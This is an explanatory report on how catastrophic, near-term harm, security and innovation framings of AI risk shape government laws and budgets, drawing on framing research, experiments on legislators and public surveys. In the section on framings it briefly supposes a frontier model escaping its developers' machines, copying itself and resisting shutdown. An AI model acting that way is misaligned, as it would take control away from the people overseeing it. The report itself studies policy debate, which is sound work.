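# How Framings of AI Risk Affect What Governments Fund and Regulate

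## What a risk framing is and how it could reach a law or a budget

Governments act on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by passing laws and spending public money. People who want them to act on the risks of AI have to describe those risks to ministers, legislators and officials. Some describe a possible catastrophe, others describe harm that AI is already doing to people, and others describe a national security problem. The choice of description could greatly affect what governments do, or governments might make the same decisions anyway. Evidence on this question comes from experiments, hearings, speeches, national strategies, budgets, laws and the history of earlier technologies.

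Framing an issue means stressing some of its features in a way that suggests what the problem is and what should be done. In *Framing*, an influential account, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) described it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. He wrote that frames typically "diagnose, evaluate, and prescribe". His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters who used it identified certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side.

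The parts of a framing that matter most for policy are the diagnosis and the response. The diagnosis is what the speaker takes the problem to be, including who or what causes it, and the response is the action the speaker proposes. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, make a similar distinction between "diagnostic" and "prognostic" framing. They cite research suggesting that a movement's diagnosis narrows the range of solutions its members find reasonable. But the narrowing is loose, and members can still disagree about both solutions and causes. The American movement against the death penalty split between those who wanted abolition and those who worked to save clients one at a time. Peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear weapons were a threat but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame the defence industry, runaway technology, capitalism or the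 superpowers.

### One model under each framing

Suppose a company builds a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and finds that it can discover flaws in software and write code to exploit them. People who accept that finding could still disagree about whether the model is a problem and, if so, what kind.

Catastrophic framing presents AI as a possible cause of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. A speaker who uses it treats the flaw-finding model as a step toward loss of control, because a system that can break into computers might one day escape from its developers' machines, copy itself elsewhere and resist a shutdown. The speaker might call for compulsory testing before release, a legal power to halt training, or public money for research on controlling such systems. This framing can also discourage the people who use it. Benford and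 Snow report that when disarmament activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they felt less able to do anything about it.

Near-term harm framing presents AI as already harming identifiable people, through discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, harm to children or job loss, for example. Under this framing, the same model helps criminals defraud households. They use the flaws it finds to break into a retailer's systems, steal customers' details and empty their accounts. The response relies on familiar law, with compensation for victims, liability for the company that sold the tool or left the flaw unfixed, and more staff for the consumer protection agency.

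Security framing presents AI as a national security matter, and it has two strands. The threat strand focuses on attacks that AI makes possible, and treats the model as a weapon that a hostile state could use against hospitals or the power grid. The race strand focuses on the risk of falling behind a rival state, which may soon have a better model.

These strands can support opposite positions on domestic regulation. If the danger is an attack using a domestic company's model, rules that require government testing, limit who may use the model and make the company guard it against theft reduce that danger. If the danger is falling behind, the same rules slow domestic developers while the rival may face no such delay, and a speaker can oppose them on grounds of national security. That speaker may also favour preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, so that developers don't face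 a separate set of rules in every state. Both strands can support some measures, such as export controls on advanced chips, which can weaken a possible attacker and protect a lead.

A speaker's vocabulary doesn't reliably show which strand they have in mind. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) quotes a congressional task force that described losing the AI contest to China as a "significant economic and national security threat to the United States". The task force used the word "threat" in an argument about the race. A researcher who counts mentions of national security without separating the strands will add together support for regulation and opposition to it.

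Innovation framing competes with all three risk framings by presenting AI mainly as a source of growth and productivity. It treats the flaw-finding model as a product that lets firms repair their software cheaply before anyone attacks it, and it favors research funding, worker training and light rules. Someone worried about the race with China could support much of the same agenda, so innovation and race framings are hard to tell apart by their proposals. Schiff sorted American discussion of AI from 2017 to 2019 into innovation, ethics and competition frames. His ethics frame is close to near-term harm framing, and his competition frame is close to the race strand. He had no separate category for catastrophe, but noted that an "AI safety" frame had since become more popular.

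People also dispute the diagnosis of single events, such as a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of a "rogue" autonomous agent made OpenAI's security failures look like the unpredictable quirks of a machine. In its view, this more dramatic diagnosis drew attention away from ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law, which already provided a response.

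### From words to outcomes

The way an issue is presented can change people's judgments. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers worded the options as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they worded the same options as deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain outcome. Framings of AI risk differ by more than wording, because they bring up different facts and remedies. A survey about AIDS, also in Entman, is a closer parallel. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

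Changing a law takes more than changing one legislator's mind. First, officials have to start asking about the issue and discussing it. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some issues get policymakers' attention and others do not. Attention is scarce, and the distraction hypothesis builds on this by claiming that attention to catastrophic AI risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. A committee may then hold a hearing to question witnesses, which puts views on the record but is not binding. Introducing a bill takes little more than a sponsor, but passing it into law requires a majority and, in the United States, normally the signature of the president or a governor.

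In the US Congress, permitting a programme and funding it are separate decisions. An authorization law permits the programme and may name a sum it can receive, while an appropriation law provides the money. Congress can authorize a large sum for testing AI models and then appropriate a small part of it, or nothing. A president's budget request is only a proposal to Congress. To enforce a law, an agency has to hire staff, write detailed rules, investigate companies and penalize the ones that break the law. An agency with new duties and no new money may do little of this.

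An effect at one step need not carry to the next, because different people control the steps and want different things. A committee chair may welcome an alarming witness for the press coverage, but the members who write appropriations have a fixed total to divide and must take the money from another programme. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites two signs that concern about existential risk from AI had grown in policy debate: the international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, and SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024. The summit brought the issue very high-level attention but placed no legal duty on any company, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Catastrophic framing may well have mattered in both cases, but neither produced a statute. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also distinguishes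 agenda setting from adoption, a term it reserves for an idea that a government has formally made its policy.

### Multiple streams and securitization

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the multiple streams account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that it deals with policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three partly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem, partly through statistics and focusing events, which are sudden events such as accidents or attacks that draw attention to a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work over possible solutions and drop those that seem unworkable, too expensive or at odds with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of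 the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. Occasionally the three streams come together in a policy window, and people promoting a solution try to attach it to the problem then getting attention, though most windows close before anyone succeeds.

In Kingdon's account, the response half of a framing matters more than campaigners might expect, because attention moves on quickly and the solution has to exist before the policy window opens. Imagine that criminals use the flaw-finding model to rob a million bank customers, and that commentators treat the robbery as a warning about loss of control. If the only finished bill in the legislature is about bank fraud, that bill is likely to pass, and catastrophic framing will have helped to pass a law about near-term harm. A framing can also win agreement but have no bill to go with it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a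 policy window with tinted glasses*, found that broad statements about ethics in US federal AI documents often failed to turn into specific solutions. Kingdon studied how issues reach the agenda, and his account explains less about the later steps, though other researchers have since extended it to decisions and implementation.

Securitization theory describes a more drastic route. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, argued that security is a speech act, meaning that saying the word is itself an action, like making a promise or a bet. A representative of the state who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The justification is survival, because no other question will matter if the state falls to the threat. Wæver warned that power holders can always try to use the label to gain control of an issue. In later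 work, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security*, offered a method for distinguishing securitization from politicization, in which an issue enters ordinary political debate. According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, securitization succeeds only if an audience such as the public or a legislature accepts the claim and tolerates the extraordinary response. The paper counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful case.

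Catastrophic framing and security framing can both use the language of existential threat, but on Wæver's account security framing is better placed to prompt government action. He held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that the "security" of anything else is an unclear idea. A threat to the nation falls to a defence ministry, with an established budget and officials whose job is to respond, whereas a threat to humanity has no equivalent institutions. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses that emergency measures escape the usual constraints of the legal and political system, so the effects of a successful security framing might appear in executive orders and export controls rather than in statutes. Similar rhetoric can also accompany different measures. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union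 and China, and starts from the puzzle that their rhetoric about AI has converged while their ways of governing it remain far apart.

### The causal problem

The same event can change both a framing and a policy, so a policy that follows a framing may not result from it. Suppose that legislators in some country begin to speak of AI as a security threat and a year later vote more money for cyber defence. A serious attack just before or during that year would have changed both the speeches and the budget, and legislators might have voted for the money however they described AI.

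Sponsors also choose the framing they expect to win. Entman thought that politicians seeking support must compete over frames, and Schiff describes framing as a strategic tool for widening or narrowing who has influence over an issue. A bill that was going to pass anyway will therefore tend to carry whatever framing is popular that year. A narrow bill against sexual deepfakes may pass because it costs little and has few organized opponents, though its sponsor will naturally talk about victims. Funding can also shape the framing. Once a defence budget includes money for AI, researchers who want a share have good reason to describe their work as defence.

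Randomized experiments avoid this problem by assigning readers to framings at random, so a difference between the groups is an effect of the text. But the outcomes they measure are modest, such as whether a legislator opened an email or how a member of the public answered a survey. Experimenters cannot randomly assign framings of a real bill and observe the vote. Survey questions also often omit the opposing framing, whereas a bill's sponsor can expect opponents to reply.

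Records of speeches, hearings and messages show the order of events in real politics. Schiff's 2024 study is a fair example of what such records can establish. He collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages about AI from the public and 1,477 from Congress, and tested whether shifts in the public's messages predicted later shifts in policymakers' messages. They did when the public discussed AI in general or its economic side, but not when it discussed ethics. Schiff warns against reading the result as strict causation, and a tweet from a member of Congress is evidence only of attention, the first step toward a law or budget.

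National strategies contain both a government's diagnosis and its proposed response, so a reader can see whether the two match, but a government can drop the plan. Budgets record actual money but are weaker evidence of motive, since an old programme can get a new label without changing what it does. A comparison of bills looks at the right outcome, whether each bill passes, but is the most distorted by the sponsor's choice of framing, because bills with different framings also differ in cost, scope and opponents.

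Tracing one government's decisions over a year can show who changed a bill, when, and what reason they gave. It can also rule out some explanations. For example, if money was in a draft budget before a framing appeared, the framing cannot be why it was first proposed. But tracing cannot show what the government would have done if its officials had heard the risk described differently. Researchers can study earlier technologies over a longer period to see whether the laws lasted and the funding continued. There are only a few such technologies, however, and each had its own industry, opponents and accidents, any of which might explain the outcome as well as the framing does.

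## Experiments on legislators and officials

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States to see what would interest them in AI policy. The two run a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, and Daniel Schiff also studied the congressional tweets. They sent the emails with a non-partisan AI think tank and published the full results in 2023. They randomly assigned six versions of the email, each with some information about AI and an invitation to a webinar for state legislators in December 2021.

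Some versions of the email told a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information in a more neutral style, with a fact sheet. Versions of both types emphasized either the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side. The control email only described the organization and linked to its website. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

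Published results show engagement 28 or 34 per cent higher than with the control email, depending on the comparison. The Schiffs' summary for general readers gives 30 per cent for stories. Stories worked as well as expert information, and the emphasis made no detectable difference among Democrats or Republicans. The China story belongs to the race strand of security framing and the Williams story is near-term harm framing, so this was a rough comparison of the two framings, and neither was detectably more effective.

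These rises are relative, so their practical size depends on how many legislators responded to the control email. If 5 in every 100 did, a rise of 28 to 34 per cent adds 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. If the researchers divided their list evenly, about 1,200 legislators received each version, and 17 to 20 more of them responded. If 20 in every 100 responded to the control email, the same rises add 5.6 to 6.8 points. Most people usually don't answer unsolicited emails, so the true gain was probably a few points at most.

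Low response rates also make the tie less conclusive. With about 2,400 emails under each emphasis and 6.5 per cent of recipients engaging, chance could produce a gap of 1.4 percentage points in either direction, about a fifth of the engagement rate. One emphasis could therefore have a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to detect.

Clicking a link is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. It takes only a moment's curiosity, an aide may be the one who clicks, and a legislator who opposes regulation may attend a webinar to hear what its supporters are planning. Framings that attract equal interest at this stage may therefore not carry equal weight in later decisions. Schiff (2022) reported in his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, that the ethics of AI received a good deal of attention in US policy discussion but was partly absorbed into concerns about innovation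 and competition with other countries.

No version of the email used catastrophic framing. A story about extinction might have drawn more clicks because it was startling, or fewer because offices dismissed the sender as a crank. The experiment also took place a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most legislators had heard much less about AI.

### Getting closer to a vote

Other experiments on state legislators measured support for policies, though not AI policies. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, tested whether research about pending bills changed legislators' support for them. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he said he worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator,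 so he could compare the legislator's positions on those four with positions on the rest. The interviewer introduced the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

Zelizer compared a briefing with no briefing, so his experiment doesn't show which framing works best. A researcher could use his method to test framings by briefing some legislators on an AI testing bill as protection against loss of control and others on it as protection against fraud, then comparing how many in each group agree to sponsor it.

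The effect of a framing may also depend on what accompanies it. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) ran an online experiment with 496 state legislators on food deserts, areas where healthy food is hard to buy. Some legislators read a story about one person and others read about a community, and some also saw a map showing how common food deserts were across the country. The map appeared to have an effect only when paired with the story about one person. The Schiffs compared stories with expert information, but a campaigner would normally use both, and the two together may have a different effect than either one alone.

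### Whether politicians resist framing better than citizens

Politicians argue for a living, so a change of wording that sways other people might not sway them. If so, experiments on ordinary citizens are a poor guide to how legislators will react. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested this on sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One task was Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

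The wording swayed politicians about as much as citizens. *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* reports the answers of 154 members of parliament (MPs) and 1,557 citizens. Among MPs, 41 per cent chose the gamble when the wording stressed lives saved and 80 per cent when it stressed deaths. Among citizens, the share rose from 36 to 71 per cent. The swing was 39 points for MPs and 35 for citizens, but with so few MPs, that gap is too small to show a real difference. The swing was only 16 points among the Israeli MPs, but there were just 29 of them, too few to draw a conclusion from.

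In a later round, the researchers described a government loan programme for small businesses that had cost $500 million and recovered less than promised, and asked whether to put in another $100 million. Of the politicians, 84 per cent voted to extend it, against 71 per cent of citizens. The size of the loss made little difference to the politicians. When the shortfall was $50 million, 86 per cent voted to continue, and when it was $200 million, 81 per cent did. Politicians also favoured whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo more than citizens did. If they behave this way with real budgets, an existing AI programme has an advantage over a new one under any framing, and a sponsor might gain more by calling a proposal an extension of current policy than by changing the risk it is meant to address.

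In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave Dutch MPs choices with real rewards and invented political dilemmas, then compared their answers with two theories. In expected utility theory, people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability, so rewording the same outcomes should not change their choices. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which wording can move. The MPs departed from expected utility theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. Another experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, found that politicians also broke the rules of expected utility theory but appeared more rational than students. Vis and Stolwijk's *In a league of their own* found that Dutch local politicians and students mostly made decisions alike.

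The studies disagree about whether politicians are as susceptible to framing as everyone else or slightly less so. Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison groups, since Sheffer and his colleagues used representative samples rather than students, who are not typical citizens. Either way, political experience doesn't seem to reduce framing effects much. Experiments on the public are therefore a reasonable first guide to how a politician might respond to a framing in private, but not to how that politician will vote after hearing from party leaders and lobbyists.

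The disease problem doesn't show which framing of AI campaigners should choose, because those framings differ in more than wording. Describing outcomes as losses made politicians more willing to gamble, which could also weaken support for regulation. A minister who sees a rival's lead as a loss, for example, might accept more danger from rapid development. Linde and Vis found that votes mattered more than policy in setting the MPs' reference point. A warning about millions of deaths might therefore move a politician less than the disease problem suggests, if voters seem unlikely to reward or punish anyone for acting on it.

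### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100. In 2022 they were almost evenly divided, but in 2023, 55 per cent expected a negative effect and 22 per cent a positive one.

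Across both years, majorities supported the following policies:

- stricter data privacy rules (80 per cent)
- retraining for workers at risk from automation (76 per cent)
- regulation to make AI systems in use "safe, robust, and fair" (72 per cent)
- stronger antitrust rules (58 per cent)
- stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55 per cent)
- audits for bias in hiring systems (52 per cent)

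Most of these fit the near-term harm framing. The third mixes safety with fairness, so a "yes" could come from someone worried about either. Officials opposed a universal basic income by 58 per cent to 24 per cent, and more opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition.

Although support for regulation rose, Hatz and her colleagues found no statistically significant change between the years in support for any particular policy. Officials may have wanted action on AI without having decided what it should be. But each person saw only five of the fifteen policies, so roughly 170 people a year judged each one. With groups that small, a real change of less than about ten points could easily be mistaken for noise.

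The rise doesn't show the effect of a framing, because the researchers asked the same questions in both years and didn't vary how they presented AI. Between the surveys, the technology changed, many officials probably tried it, and the news carried many kinds of warnings. The two surveys also reached different samples, so nobody can tell whether any individual changed their mind. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the wider surge in regulation, but say they cannot rule out other influences.

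In the survey's one randomized experiment, the researchers told some officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100, before asking about AI's effect up to that year. People worried about long-term risk often make this kind of appeal. Officials who saw the prompt gave answers that were on average 0.12 points more optimistic on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). The prompt did not mention a catastrophe, so the experiment tested only whether a longer time horizon changes people's view of AI.

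### Briefings on extinction risk

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has presented catastrophic risk directly to hundreds of lawmakers. The evidence is the advocacy group's own account, and there was no control group. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026, nearly all to parliamentarians in person rather than to their staff. More than 100 parliamentarians had supported the campaign's statement by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw it early on had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

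ControlAI's campaign shows that catastrophic framing doesn't rule out public support from mainstream politicians. It doesn't show that this framing works better than another, because ControlAI asked everyone to sign the same text. The statement also combines several framings. It begins by reporting that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It then says that specialized AI boosts growth and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and it ends by asking for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. An MP who cared only about security could comfortably sign it. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes the signatories as a coalition that recognizes superintelligence as a national security threat.

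lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counted 125 signatories by May 2026 and reported that about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. The post declares a conflict of interest, because it was written by two members of a group that works with ControlAI. The success rate may not hold for other politicians, since those who accept a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. The signatories make up about 7 per cent of the UK's roughly 1,700 parliamentarians, counting those in the devolved legislatures.

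The post also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentary supporters a year, while ControlAI gained them at a rate of about 94 a year. That is quick for a small team with no contacts in parliament, but the campaigns made different requests, used different methods and ran in different decades, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of talking about extinction. Figures from Canada are similar. Ishual (2026), who heads ControlAI's work there, reports briefing more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025 in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly support the campaign's statement.

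Researchers could test two observations from García Martínez's account. She thinks sexualized deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt existing law and look into AI more deeply. If she is right, a present harm helped create an audience for a warning about extinction, whereas the distraction hypothesis suggests that the two simply compete for attention. She also recalls a parliamentarian who stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian was already persuaded of the problem but didn't know how to act on it, so she now brings up possible actions earlier in the conversation.

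In March 2026 ControlAI's supporters proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills from individual members rather than the government very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

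## Survey experiments on the public

Researchers can recruit thousands of ordinary citizens, so experiments on the public can compare more framings than experiments on legislators can, including the catastrophic framing that the Schiffs left out of their emails. Experiments on the public can also test part of the distraction hypothesis, the idea that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to present harms.

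People with very different interests have argued for this hypothesis. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of talk about existential risk, sees such talk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg made a related complaint while an executive at Meta, one of those companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects these and other examples. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took the same side, warning that talk of doomsday would encourage countries to race each other, weaken calls for regulation and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

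*AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about extinction divert attention from sharing AI's benefits fairly and managing the transition to societies built around it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee took a similar view, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

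### What catastrophic headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

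Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines, which were real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

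Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Under the distraction hypothesis, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
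|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

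The adjustment makes the test stricter, because researchers who test dozens of hypotheses will find some effects by chance. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one decrease narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in the second. By a rough calculation, the third experiment's figures are consistent with a true fall in perceived impact of up to about 0.2 points out of ten.

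The article's title slightly overstates these results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. There is still fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss discrimination or job loss. Participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

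A person can worry more about two things at once, but institutions have limited time and staff. A parliamentary committee with ten hearing days can't spend eight on loss of control and still hold five on fraud, and a regulator with thirty staff faces the same limit. The distraction hypothesis is partly about such institutions, so it could be true of them even if citizens' concern about present harms did not change. Ministers may also respond more to company heads and scientific advisers than to the public. Finally, the experiments measured reactions to a single set of headlines, whereas critics have in mind years of coverage.

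Swoboda and colleagues break the institutional side of the argument into claims that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They find little support for any of them. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and could have caused the surge in worry too. They also point out that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

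Their examples show that governments kept acting on present harms, but not whether they would have done more without the talk of extinction. Budgets are a more direct test of that. They also concede that there may be some trade-offs between kinds of risk. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral judge of whether such warnings do harm.

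### Which message people choose

Campaigners may get one minute of a voter's time and have to decide what to say in it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and people chose the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times.

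Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction are also catastrophic framing, so the poor result may be specific to extinction or loss of control. The ranking also depends on how well the team wrote three messages. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, was so unpopular that it lowered the average for the whole theme.

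According to the paper, jobs and children have the highest potential to mobilize people. Participants only said which message they found compelling, and none signed anything or contacted a representative, so even the top-ranked message might persuade nobody to act. The test also had no control group, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade someone who would otherwise have heard nothing. The team's focus groups give some reason to doubt that jobs would mobilize people, because participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

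Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer, because they want to build public pressure for regulation. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and hope to reduce that risk by drawing attention to other harms. They argue that a scandal over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which might later help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that their strategy could produce only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, sceptics about superintelligence similarly suggest that work on present concerns can also counter longer-term risks.

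Their results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi. Catastrophic headlines can leave concern about jobs intact and still be a worse choice for a campaigner than a message about jobs. The two sets of results differ in what they imply about the downside of catastrophic framing. A campaigner loses nothing by mentioning extinction if people add one worry to another, but a campaigner with room for only one message would have to give up a more popular one.

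Neither study reports whether catastrophic framing changes support for a policy. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article mainly covers how people rated the risks. Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, comes closer to testing the effect on policy support. In its experiment, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk, or none. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

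All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, with 9 per cent of its readers rating the risk extremely high, against 2 per cent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Average support for the regulator was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. García Martínez drew a similar lesson from her briefings.

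Johanna urges caution about the results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment also included no article about near-term harm, so it can't show which framing wins more support. It does suggest that a theme that ranks last can still shift opinion on a law, at least for the length of a survey.

### Support for spending and support for rules

Someone can want the government to spend more on AI without wanting it to regulate AI more, or the reverse. A question about "government action" combines the two, but a few experiments measure support for each separately.

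Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested two framings of AI's environmental effects in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. The positive text, a kind of innovation framing, said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent in combination with other policies. The negative text, which described a present or near-term harm without identifiable victims, said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. A control group read neither text.

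People then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. The positive text raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, and the negative text lowered it by 6.3. The texts had smaller effects on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged about 42 in the control group. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2.

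According to the paper's abstract, positive messages reduce support for regulation, but the combined result misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.069), even with a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. The fall was clearer when the text cited a news article (6 points, p = 0.034). The increase in support after the negative text passes the one-sided test (p = 0.027) but would narrowly fail a two-sided one. The statistical evidence for the large effect on subsidies is much stronger, but that effect has an obvious explanation. People had just read that AI saves energy in buildings when the researchers asked whether the government should help pay for AI that does this. A text about AI in medicine would probably have raised support for that subsidy less.

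Sponsors seeking funding may do better by describing the benefits of what the money will buy. It is less clear that praising AI in general weakens support for regulation.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants went straight to the questions, while the others first read one of three invented statements by a politician about automation and AI. One statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised policies to promote the technology. Another predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The third was a balanced version that combined the two.

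In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up technology companies, for redistribution and for education, and by similar amounts. The optimistic and balanced statements also raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points. Pessimism about jobs therefore made people more likely to want intervention without making it much clearer to them which policies they wanted. The local officials in Hatz's surveys showed a similar pattern.

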